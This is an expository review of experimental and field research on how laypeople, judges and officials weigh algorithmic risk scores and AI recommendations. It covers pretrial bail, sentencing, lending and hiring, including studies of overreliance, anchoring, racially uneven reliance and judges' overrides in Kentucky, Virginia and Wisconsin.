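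Online participants in label experiments meet most of the conditions under which people give more weight to advice labelled as automated. They have no expertise in the task, have seen no errors and usually face a question with a numerical answer. An experienced judge knows the task, has a strong opinion of her own, may remember defendants whom the score got wrong, and probably thinks that each case deserves individual attention. These experiments therefore give some reason to expect that laypeople will favour a score and judges will discount it, even without any difference in accountability.

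### How much weight would be too much

People can give an algorithm more weight than a human adviser and still rely on it too little, as Logg and colleagues' largest experiment shows. The researchers told one group that the advice came from a single person, picked at random from 314, and another that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. The best weight is about 0.5 for a single person's advice and close to 1 for the average of 314 people. Participants gave the person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they fell short of the best weight by 0.26 for the person and 0.66 for the algorithm.

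The same weight of 0.34 would be too high for a bad score. If errors are independent and neither estimate is biased, it is right when the error variance of the advice is about twice that of the person's own estimate. A caseworker who moves a third of the way towards a score relies on it too little if the score is more accurate than she is, and too much if its error variance is three or four times hers. In the photograph experiments the advice was almost exactly right, so any additional trust improved the result, and experiments of this kind cannot detect overreliance.

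Much of the research also starts from the assumption that people use algorithms too little. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments, found that attempts to reduce algorithm aversion work, with an overall effect of 0.23. Greater use is an improvement only if the algorithm is good enough to justify it, which is disputed for scores like COMPAS.

To find overreliance, researchers have to include wrong advice that participants could recognise as wrong. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system about the greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. They could see the correct figure in a table, so accepting a wrong suggestion was clearly overreliance. Their attitudes to AI, surveyed at least a week earlier, predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Sceptics caught more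 errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions.

Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may simply be more careful people. But the experiment did randomly vary how much effort it took to disagree. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made fewer corrections and accepted more errors, as the limited time and attention explanation predicts. Paying participants for accuracy made no consistent difference.

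## Experiments in which people decide about defendants, applicants and borrowers

Some experiments more closely resemble decisions in courts and banks by giving participants real case files and a real risk score. Most participants are still laypeople recruited online. But the researchers know what the defendants and borrowers later did, so they can check whether the score made participants' answers better or worse.

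### Laypeople with a risk score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) built a score from the records of 47,141 American felony defendants released before trial. It estimated the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be rearrested, and its AUC of 0.67 was typical of the tools that courts use. They asked 554 people to estimate this chance for 25 defendants each, in steps of 10 percentage points. Everyone read a short profile with the five facts the score used, plus the defendant's race and gender. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw the score.

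Participants earned a bonus for each prediction according to

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was rearrested and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 20 percent earns 0.96 if the defendant stays out of trouble and 0.36 if not. Participants without the score averaged 0.756 and those with it 0.786, while the score alone would have earned 0.807. If a prediction above 50 percent counts as a flag, the score also reduced participants' false positive rate from 17.7 to 14.8 percent. On its own it would have wrongly flagged 10.1 percent.

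Seeing the score moved the average prediction 61 percent of the way from people's unaided estimate to the score. People gave the score more weight than they gave an algorithm's advice in the experiments with photographs and songs, but probably still too little, because a person who has only the facts used to calculate the score can add almost nothing to it. Of the participants who described their strategy, the ten who followed the score completely earned the most (0.81) and the nine who ignored it earned the least (0.77), although these groups are tiny and chose their own strategies.

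Later the same year, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen varied how people saw the score. They had 1,156 people make predictions about defendants and 732 about borrowers from the online lender Lending Club, with each person judging 40 cases. Some saw no score and some saw only the score. For others, the researchers filled in the score as the default answer, asked for the participant's own prediction first, explained which facts had raised or lowered the score, or revealed the true outcome after each case.

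The table gives the average reward for each condition where Green and Chen report it. The last two rows are calculated from the share of cases with a bad outcome, which was 32.3 percent for defendants and 26 percent for loans.

| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score shown | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own prediction first, then the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score shown, outcome revealed after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
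| The score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering "30 percent" every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |
| Answering "50 percent" every time | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Without a score, participants did about as well as someone who never read the files and always answered "50 percent". With a score they did better, but slightly worse than someone who knew roughly how common defaults or violations were and gave that rate for everyone. So the score may have helped partly by showing participants how common these outcomes are.

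The group that made initial predictions before seeing each case's score provides some support for this. Those predictions were better than the predictions of people who never saw any scores (0.772 compared with 0.750 for defendants, and 0.799 compared with 0.757 for borrowers). Green and Chen conclude that seeing the scores for earlier cases had trained these participants.

Revealing outcomes had the opposite effect. In the first pretrial case, 43 percent of participants in this group gave exactly the score's number, but after they had seen one outcome, the share fell to an average of 26 percent. They also began to answer "0 percent" much more often. Outcomes are always yes or no, and many participants apparently started to guess yes or no themselves, which greatly reduced their reward when they were wrong. This result suggests that feedback on individual cases can make people use a good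 score worse, even though a lack of feedback may help explain why people trust a score too much.

### Recognising when the score is wrong

A court that leaves the final decision to a judge usually assumes that the judge can tell when to disregard the score. Green and Chen tested a version of this ability in both experiments by asking participants how accurate they thought the score was and comparing their answers with its actual accuracy on the cases each participant saw.

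In their first experiment, Green and Chen found no relationship between participants' ratings of the score and its performance, although its average reward ranged from 0.69 for some participants to 0.91 for others. People who were more confident in their own predictions performed slightly worse. In the second experiment, participants' ratings either had no relationship with the score's performance or were higher when it had done worse.

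The lack of a relationship between participants' ratings of the score and its performance is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems. Everyone used the same score, and it did better for some participants only because they happened to draw easier cases. Someone who correctly sensed its overall accuracy would have given the same rating whichever cases they drew. Most participants also never learned the outcomes, so they could not know how well the score had done. The group that did learn them provides stronger evidence, because they saw 40 outcomes each and their ratings still bore no relationship to the score's performance.

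Green and Chen also examined whether people gave the score more weight when its prediction turned out to be better. This happened only among participants who judged borrowers and saw an explanation of the score. In three of the five pretrial conditions, people gave better predictions less weight. The remaining six conditions across both tasks showed no clear relationship.

The participants in this experiment also had little chance of finding the score's errors. If 100 defendants have a score of 30 percent and 30 of them violate the terms of their release, the score is "wrong" about those 30 in the sense that its prediction earns a low reward. But nothing in the profile separates them from the other 70, since the score already uses nearly all the information in it. The experiment therefore shows that people cannot find a score's errors by rereading the facts behind it. It did not test whether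 they can find them with additional information, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

Researchers can also separate following a score too often from following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* describes a way to do this for choices between one's own answer and an AI's. The framework (2024) compares four average payoffs:

- B, what participants actually earned;
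- R₀, what they could have earned by always following the better of the two sources;
- R, what an ideal decision-maker would earn by choosing the source more likely to do well in each case;
- Rₘ, what the ideal decision-maker would earn if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as participants did.

The loss from following the AI too often or too rarely is then (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀), and the loss from following it in the wrong cases is (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀).

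The 2024 paper applies these formulas to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people accepted an AI's recommendations more often than was ideal. Accepting too many lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting recommendations in the wrong cases. Making such people more sceptical in general would do little good, because they would also reject correct recommendations.

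### Whether people anchor on a score

Vaccaro and Waldo (2019) found that risk scores act as anchors, while Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, found that they do not. These findings seem to contradict each other, but the two teams changed different things in their experiments.

Vaccaro and Waldo showed people recruited online the profiles of 40 defendants from Broward County, with altered COMPAS scores, and asked them to rate each defendant's risk. One group saw scores lowered by 3 points and the other saw scores raised by 3, except where this would have taken a score below 0 or above 10. The average rating was 3.88 in the low-score group and 5.96 in the high-score group. The displayed scores differed between the groups by 3 to 6 points, depending on the defendant, so participants' ratings moved by between a third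 and two thirds of that difference.

Fogliato and colleagues kept the score the same and varied when people saw it. Their 531 participants estimated how likely offenders in Pennsylvania were to be rearrested within three years, and gave a yes-or-no prediction. For 25 offenders, half the participants saw the score together with the profile. The others gave their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the score. If the score anchored people's judgments, those who saw it at the start should have given final answers closer to it.

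People who saw the score before making an estimate gave answers that were 16.1 percentage points from it on average, compared with 13.3 points for those who answered first and then saw the score. The people who answered first had been 18.8 points away before seeing it. One possible reason is that being asked for a second answer makes people pay more attention to the score and feel invited to revise. Participants who answered first also reported changing their estimates much more often. In Green and Chen's second experiment, filling in the score as the default answer did not lead to significantly different accuracy from simply showing it, which is another reason to doubt strong anchoring.

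These results are compatible. Vaccaro and Waldo showed that people move towards a score even when it is wrong. Fogliato and colleagues also found that people moved towards the score, by 37 percent of the distance on average, but they did not find that people move further when they see the score first. Participants who saw a falsified COMPAS score had good reason to think it informative, unlike the people who watched Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. Treating the score as ordinary evidence might have led them to give it the same weight.

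Fogliato and colleagues concluded that seeing the score first made no difference to accuracy. The 2024 reanalysis, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reports that people who answered first relied on the score to a more appropriate degree, relative to what they could have achieved, but were slightly worse at choosing the cases in which to follow it. Answering first may therefore correct how much people rely on a score without helping them recognise its mistakes.

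### Numbers move more than verdicts

How strongly a score seems to influence people also depends on the kind of answer researchers collect. Participants in Fogliato and colleagues' study often changed their percentage estimates substantially after seeing the score, but changed only 10.2 percent of their yes-or-no predictions. The share of these predictions that matched the one implied by the score rose from 61.7 to 65.4 percent, so disagreement fell by about a tenth.

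Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, also studied yes-or-no predictions about defendants. Participants first made their own prediction and then saw the machine's. They reportedly changed only about 7 percent of their answers. This figure understates the influence of the advice, because people have no reason to change an answer that matches the machine's. If the machine's prediction differed from 35 percent of first answers, for example, changing 7 percent of all answers would mean switching in one out of five cases where the two differed.

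People don't follow a fixed rule when they turn probability estimates into yes-or-no predictions. To be right as often as possible, a person should predict a rearrest whenever they think it more likely than not. Fogliato and colleagues' participants predicted a rearrest in 26 percent of the cases where they had put the chance below 50 percent, and only about a third always applied the 50 percent rule. Across predictions made with and without the score, they expected 59 percent of offenders to be rearrested, but 42 percent actually were. The score implied a rearrest for about 30 percent.

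This helps explain why researchers disagree about whether scores improve people's accuracy. Green and Chen measured the accuracy of percentage estimates and found clear improvements. Vaccaro and Waldo, in a separate experiment with 225 people, counted correct yes-or-no predictions. Participants were right 54 percent of the time without COMPAS scores and 51 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance, although COMPAS alone was right 65 percent of the time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalyzed Fogliato and colleagues' data and found both patterns. People with the score gave more accurate percentages than people without it, but their yes-or-no predictions were about equally accurate.

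Accuracy also remained low in absolute terms. Fogliato and colleagues' participants were right about 57.5 percent of the time with the score's help, while predicting "no rearrest" every time would have been right in 58 percent of cases. These participants learned the outcome only for their first 14 offenders, whereas the untrained people who matched COMPAS in Dressel and Farid's study learned it after every prediction.

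### How much risk should count

A risk score can change people's decisions without changing their estimate of the risk. A judge who thinks a defendant has a 40 percent chance of being rearrested still has to weigh that chance against his liberty, his job and his ability to prepare a defence. Seeing a risk score might lead her to give the risk more weight.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested the effect of risk scores on 2,140 laypeople. One group considered defendants awaiting trial, and the other considered applications for government home improvement loans, which are meant for people on low incomes who cannot get affordable credit from a bank. In each group, about a quarter of participants estimated risks and the rest decided whom to detain or refuse. Half of those estimating and half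 of those deciding saw a score, given as a percentage with no recommendation.

The researchers asked different people for estimates and decisions, because asking someone about risk would already draw attention to it. To measure the risk that the decision-makers perceived, they used the average estimate that other participants had given for the same person, with or without the score. They then compared decisions at the same level of perceived risk.

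For defendants, the score made decisions depend more on risk. It lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30 percent and raised it by 8.7 points at 60 percent. The published coefficients imply that the effect changes direction at a perceived risk of about 42 percent.

For loans, the score made people stricter at every level of perceived risk. When participants put an applicant's risk at 30 percent, they had an 8.7 percent chance of refusing the loan if they had not seen the score and an 18.8 percent chance if they had. Participants refused about as many loans with the score (23.1 percent) as without it (22.1 percent), even though the score lowered their average estimate of the risk from 38.5 to 24.3 percent.

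Green and Chen used simulations to estimate what would have happened if the score had changed people's estimates of risk but not how they weighed it. Participants would have refused 14.9 percent of loans, compared with 23.2 percent when the weighing changed too. In the pretrial simulation, the change in weighing reduced detention overall, but by more for white defendants than for black defendants, so the gap in their detention rates grew from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

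Green and Chen interpret these results as evidence that scores draw attention to risk at the expense of other aims. They rule out that the score merely made participants more confident in their estimates. But their method assumes that people making decisions have the same risk in mind as people asked to give a percentage. Without a score, laypeople may give a percentage that is much too high and still decide as if the risk were moderate. A score would then correct their estimate without changing their decision, which is consistent with the unchanged average loan refusal rate. This is a serious possibility because estimates and verdicts were only weakly linked in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment.

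The result for defendants is harder to explain in this way, because the score changed the detention rate in opposite directions for low-risk and high-risk defendants. Fear of blame can't explain it either, since these participants received no recommendation and were not accountable to anyone.

Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who saw a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not, although their own decisions had come to depend more on risk.

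An experiment by Skeem and colleagues suggests that scores can also affect professional judges in unexpected ways. According to Green and Chen's summary, 340 judges sentenced fictional defendants, and seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a well-off one. One possible reason is that judges treat poverty partly as a mitigating circumstance when they have no score, but as a sign of danger when they see one. The design could not show whether the assessment changed the judges' estimates of the risk or the importance they gave it. In a smaller study with the same limitation, 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence when they saw the assessment, and a low-risk defendant a shorter one.

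### Following a score for some people more than for others

Scores can influence decisions about some people more than others, which an average does not show. In Green and Chen's first experiment, scores that were lower than participants' usual estimates had about the same influence whether the defendant was black or white. Scores that were higher moved estimates 68 percent of the way to the score for black defendants and 54 percent for white defendants. Green and Chen call such differences "disparate interactions".

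The effect was smaller than the percentages make it sound. On average, a higher score raised the estimate by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, and the difference of 1.2 points was not quite statistically significant. Participants also gave a higher number than the score more often for black defendants (30 percent of cases) than for white defendants (22 percent). This seems to be partly because they counted prior arrests and convictions again when the score already included them.

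In their second experiment, Green and Chen found a larger racial gap among people who saw the score without first making their own prediction. The score raised their estimates by 50 percent of the distance to the score for black defendants and by 12 percent for white defendants. When participants made their own prediction first, the gap shrank from 38 percentage points to 7. Fogliato and colleagues could not replicate the racial effect in their data. Their score used race as an input and Green and Chen's did not, but it is unclear whether this explains the different result. The racial effect is therefore less certain than the finding that people move their estimates part of the way towards a score.

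Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) looked for a similar pattern in public administration. They call it selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person's group. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received a prediction attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. In the second, with 904 people, participants followed predictions more often when these matched a stereotype, and the effect was similar for both sources.

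The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that these officials were unusually alert to discrimination because a scandal over childcare benefits had recently exposed the harm a biased algorithm had done. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the scandal's effect from that of other differences between officials and ordinary citizens.

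None of the three experiments found that people followed an algorithm more than a human expert. Participants may still have given too much weight to both. The results suggest that an official who accepts a prejudiced prediction may be influenced more by the prejudice than by the fact that a computer made the prediction.

### Recommendations about job applicants and borrowers

Wilson and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that people follow biased recommendations in hiring. They had 528 people choose among job applicants in 1,526 scenarios, with help from a simulated AI system. The applicants were equally qualified, and their names and group memberships indicated their race. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose applicants of different races at about equal rates. When the system favoured applicants of one race, participants also favoured them in up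 to 90 percent of cases.

The recommendations strongly influenced participants, and an employer whose staff behaved this way would be discriminating. But the result does not show that participants chose worse employees. When two applicants are equally good, following the recommendation does not reduce accuracy, and a person might use it to break the tie. The same person might reject the recommendation if the other applicant were clearly better. To find out, researchers would have to vary the applicants' qualifications and measure how large the difference must be before people overrule the system.

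The harm in such cases lies in the pattern across many decisions. Someone who always accepts the recommended applicant from an equally qualified pair can defend each choice, yet may never hire anyone from the group the system disfavours. An overseer who sees one pair at a time would have trouble noticing the pattern.

In an experiment that Gaudeul and colleagues ran for the European Commission, 1,411 professionals made hiring or lending decisions with help from an AI system that was either fair or discriminatory. They followed the discriminatory system's advice as often as the fair system's. Taken alone, this suggests that human overseers do not screen out discriminatory recommendations.

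How much the professionals relied on the advice is less clear. They reportedly agreed with it in about 55 percent of cases, and in a choice between two candidates, someone who ignored the advice and flipped a coin would agree with it half the time. If some decisions followed the advice automatically and the others matched it only by chance, the share that followed automatically would be 10 percent:

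0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The true share could be lower if the professionals already tended to prefer the same candidates as the AI system, or higher if they preferred the other candidates. Finding out would require comparing their choices with those of people who saw no advice.

The equal rates may therefore mean that professionals failed to recognise discrimination, or that they paid little attention to either system. Either would be a problem for an agency that wants people to catch biased recommendations. Someone who overrules a discriminatory system at random will correct some of its decisions, but will also reject good recommendations and may add her own prejudices.

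### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of these participants had little reason to try hard. In Green and Chen's second experiment, a perfect prediction about a defendant earned five cents. Going by the average rewards, participants who saw the score in the simplest form would have earned about six cents more over the 40 cases if they had copied it every time. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, participants spent a median of 10 seconds on each assessment. The researchers had excluded about 900 of the 1,438 people who started the survey for failing a check on whether they were reading the profiles.

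Real judges often make pretrial decisions in a hurry too, but they may have to answer for them. That accountability could make them read the file more carefully, or it could make them follow the score to protect themselves from blame. An experiment that does not hold participants accountable cannot show which effect is stronger.

Laypeople's lack of professional experience is also hard to correct for. Green and Chen argue that laypeople are a useful guide because judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases in other experiments. Fogliato and colleagues would not be surprised if judges responded similarly to their prediction task. Both arguments are about how people process the same limited information, and neither accounts for what judges may have learned from past cases.

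A judge also has more information than the participants in these experiments, who read a short profile that contained roughly what the score already used. Copying the score was close to the best they could do. The experiments therefore cannot show how often the extra facts heard in court help a judge correct a score, and how often they only make her more confident in a worse prediction.

Predicting rearrest is only part of a judge's job. Fogliato and colleagues compared their participants' predictions with real sentences in Pennsylvania. Among people convicted of drug offences, judges jailed 68 percent of those charged with felonies and 21 percent of those charged with less serious misdemeanours, although the two groups had similar rearrest rates (47 and 45 percent). A judge who jails someone with a low score may therefore be punishing a serious crime rather than disputing the forecast.

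## What judges do with risk scores

To learn how scores affect judges in court, researchers need to compare similar defendants whose judges received different advice. Experiments with laypeople can't show this effect. Comparing courts that use a score with courts that don't is not enough, because the courts may have differed before the score was introduced.

Many studies compare the same courts before and after they adopted a score. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies and found, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, that the odds of incarceration with scores were 0.63 times the odds without them. If half of all defendants would otherwise have been incarcerated, the share would fall to about 39 percent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reduction small, but 11 fewer people in every 100 would not be trivial. The bigger problem is that more than half of the studies had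 a serious risk of bias. A court may adopt a score as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people, and that effort alone could explain the lower odds.

### Kentucky: the same score with and without a recommendation

In Kentucky, a pretrial officer phones a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail and describes the case, and the judge sets bail within a few minutes. In 2011 the officers were already calculating a risk score from 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. They could tell the judge whether the score was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but they didn't have to.

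A law that took effect that June required the call to include the risk level. It also recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money bail, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges who disagreed with a recommendation only had to give a brief reason, such as "flight risk."

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) was the first study of the reform. It used an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after a reform with what would be expected from the earlier trend. Bail decisions changed after the law, but the change faded over time.

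This method can't separate the effect of the reform from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Kentucky's law was about 150 pages long and also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, so the defendants who reached a judge afterwards may have differed from those who did before. Stevenson's comparison also can't separate the effect of hearing the risk level from the effect of the recommendation.

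Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tried to separate them. She excluded offences for which police now had to issue citations, leaving more than 130,000 cases. She then compared how bail changed for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, whose cases now carried a recommendation, with how it changed for high-risk defendants, whose cases did not. Before the law, judges released 31 percent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points, with no similar increase for high-risk defendants.

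Judges still required money bail from about half of the defendants for whom the law recommended against it. The recommendation changed about one decision in seven, but counting only overrides would suggest that judges paid little attention to it.

Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff. Someone with 13 points differs little from someone with 14, but only the first came with a recommendation. After the law, the rate of lenient bail differed by 12.7 percentage points between the two sides of the cutoff. Part of this gap has other causes, because the label also changes from "moderate" to "high" at the cutoff and previous felony convictions become more common. Those differences already existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, which leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

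That figure may still be too high, because some judges didn't hear the risk level before the law and did afterwards. Albright estimated how many from the cutoff between "low" and "moderate", where the label changes but the recommendation stays the same. There the label made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the level in about 80 percent of cases (7.9 / 9.9). If L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", the effect of the recommendation is

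R = 6.2 − 0.2 × L.

L can be anything from 0 to 8.1 points, so R is between 4.6 and 6.2.

| Cases | Lenient bail without the recommendation | Increase, in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 | about 50% |
| Misdemeanours with a score of 0 | 66% | 15 | 22% |
| At the cutoff for "high" risk | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 | 30 to 40% |

The range in the last row is less certain than it looks because it treats the 80 percent as exact, when that figure depends on less than three months of data from before the law. The misdemeanour cases are a useful check because a defendant with a minor charge and no risk factors is obviously low risk. Hearing the risk level should have given the judge no new information, yet lenient bail became much more common in these cases.

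### Why the recommendation worked

Albright attributes the effect to liability, much as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. A judge who follows the recommendation and releases someone who then commits a crime can blame the legislature that made the recommendation. She cites reports that judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

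Her results are good evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges about risk, since most judges already had that information. But they don't show that liability was the reason judges followed the recommendation. Judges may have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or found going along slightly easier than giving a reason. Liability alone also makes it hard to explain why the effect faded in Stevenson's study, because the recommendation offered judges the same protection in later years as in the first, though they may have learned that it protected them less than they had hoped.

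None of these explanations involves judges overestimating the score's accuracy. The cutoff of 14 was a political choice, and ninety percent of defendants scored below it. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4, which would have produced far fewer recommendations to be lenient from the same scores, would have matched the judges' existing practice. Kentucky's judges were responding at least partly to legislators who wanted less money bail, and the study did not test whether their decisions became more accurate.

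A similar change in immigration detention also suggests that recommendations influence decisions. Albright reports that Hausman (2024) found that releases by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50 percent after the agency's software stopped recommending release. But the software's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the fall may not be due to the recommendations alone.

### The same recommendation in different courtrooms

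A uniform score might seem likely to make treatment more uniform. Albright (2024), in an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that in Kentucky it did the opposite. Before the law, black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for black defendants. (The 2025 version no longer includes this analysis.)

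If judges had followed every recommendation, black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points, and the additional 6 points arose because judges overrode some recommendations.

Most of this racial difference came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges treating black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed the response to the law to vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent, and what remained could have been due to chance. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are black, while in a handful more than 30 percent are. Judges who saw more black defendants responded less to the recommendation. The average response was 15 points, and a judge's response was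 about 4 points weaker for every 10 points higher the black share of their defendants was.

Stevenson's earlier findings are consistent with this. She found no remaining change in racial disparities once she allowed for different trends in different courts. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties may expect a recommendation to give them less political protection. Judges in those counties may also differ in experience, or may have seen more of the people they released get into trouble.

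The Kentucky result differs from the "disparate interactions" in Green and Chen's experiments, where the same people gave a score more weight for black defendants. In Kentucky the gap could grow even if every judge treated black and white defendants alike, so a researcher who checked each judge separately for bias might find none.

### Virginia: frequent overrides and declining influence

In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. It came with a recommendation on whether to divert the offender to another punishment. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied its effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. They found, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, that judges often overrode the recommendation and that its influence declined over time.

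When judges overrode the recommendation, age, marital status and employment all predicted more lenient sentences than it implied, while black defendants received longer ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the racial difference may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group. The leniency is harder to classify as a mistake. A judge who spares a 19-year-old may accept the forecast that young people reoffend more often but reject the recommendation because she considers them less to blame.

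Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation to divert. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and slightly more people would have reoffended. They assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so the increase in reoffending may be larger than they estimated.

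The score's influence declined, possibly because judges noticed mistakes and became more careful, because they went back to old habits, or because new judges replaced those trained when the score was introduced. Only the first explanation would mean that judges were correcting their initial overreliance. The decline alone doesn't show whether the recommendations they stopped following were the bad ones.

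### Whose overrides improve on the score

A judge may override a recommendation because she thinks the score is wrong about a defendant, or because she accepts the forecast but wants to release more or fewer people than the recommendations would. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates the two by comparing each judge's decisions with those based on the score alone if the same share of defendants were released.

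Imagine that a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss court or are rearrested. Angelova and colleagues would compare that 13 with the number who would have done so if she had released the 70 with the lowest scores. If that number is 11, her departures from the score made things worse. If it is 15, she must have known something useful that was missing from the score. Her general leniency doesn't affect the comparison, because both groups have 70 people.

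The judge detained some of those 70 low-scoring defendants, so we don't know what they would have done if released. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, Angelova and colleagues estimate the missing outcomes from defendants whom more lenient judges released. They can do this because the court they studied, in a large mid-Atlantic city, assigned cases to judges more or less at random. By law, judges there may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so other aims should explain fewer of the overrides than in sentencing.

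The judges responded to the recommendations. Release rates dropped sharply at the score where the advice changed from "release" to "detain". But judges often overrode the recommendations, for defendants with low scores as well as high ones. On average, these overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, compared with releasing the same number of people in order of their scores.

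In this sense, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the score and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent could have achieved a lower rate of misconduct by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges differed mainly in how they used information that the score left out. They were similar in age and other demographic traits, political affiliation and experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups overrode the score about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

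Angelova and colleagues report that the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which are a better one. These judges also became more likely to detain people with low scores after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did, and rated mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail as less important.

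An earlier draft of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) also found that the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for the sake of racial equality. These judges' overrides widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct, while the better judges' overrides generally narrowed it.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the sample had only 62 judges, so the better group had about six people. That is too few to say with confidence what makes a judge good at assessing risk. The finding that most overrides were bad is more secure, since Angelova and colleagues got similar results with different definitions of misconduct and for different groups of defendants. But it would be wrong to apply this finding to courts that use a less accurate score.

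### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The cleanest way to measure a score's effect is to choose at random which cases come with one. Imai and colleagues did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, in what *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes as the first field experiment of its kind. In randomly selected cases, the judge received Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores and a recommendation. The judge mainly chose between releasing the defendant on a signed promise to return and requiring cash bail.

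Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the trial covered 1,891 cases. When judges had the PSA, their decisions matched its recommendation 70 percent of the time. False positives and false negatives for reoffending were about as common with the PSA as without it, for both men and women and across racial groups.

Judges often make the decision the PSA would recommend without seeing it, so the 70 percent does not mean that the PSA determined 70 percent of decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the study by Ben-Michael and colleagues that found the PSA to be worse than unaided judges, also compares the PSA's recommendations with decisions judges made without it. In 54.1 percent of those cases, the judge released the defendant on a signature and the PSA would have recommended the same. In another 20.7 percent, the judge did so although the PSA would have recommended cash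 bail. In the other 25.2 percent, the judge required cash. Decisions made without the PSA matched its recommendations in at least 54 percent of cases and possibly in as many as 79 percent, so seeing it may have changed very few decisions.

The number of judges matters even more than the number of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write about "judges" in the trial, but Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, state that only one judge took part. Imai and colleagues also refer to "a judge" in their description of the experiment. If Raji and Liu are right, the trial shows fairly precisely how one person responded but is weak evidence of how others would. Angelova and colleagues found that some judges outperform a score while most do worse, so a second judge in Dane County might have produced a different result.

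Raji and Liu also argue that the design of such a trial can change how the judge behaves. Analysts usually assume that showing a score in one case has no effect on decisions in other cases. But the judge in Dane County saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases, and a judge who wants to treat everyone alike might respond by ignoring it whenever it appears.

In Raji and Liu's simplest model, a judge follows risk scores only when the share of cases that come with one exceeds a threshold, τ. If τ is 0.6 and a trial provides scores in half the cases, the judge never follows them and the trial finds no effect. If the court then provides scores in every case, the same judge always follows them. Raji and Liu add that the trial's design could also matter because a judge may give the scores less attention when too many defendants are labelled high risk, or when she has seen scores turn out to be wrong.

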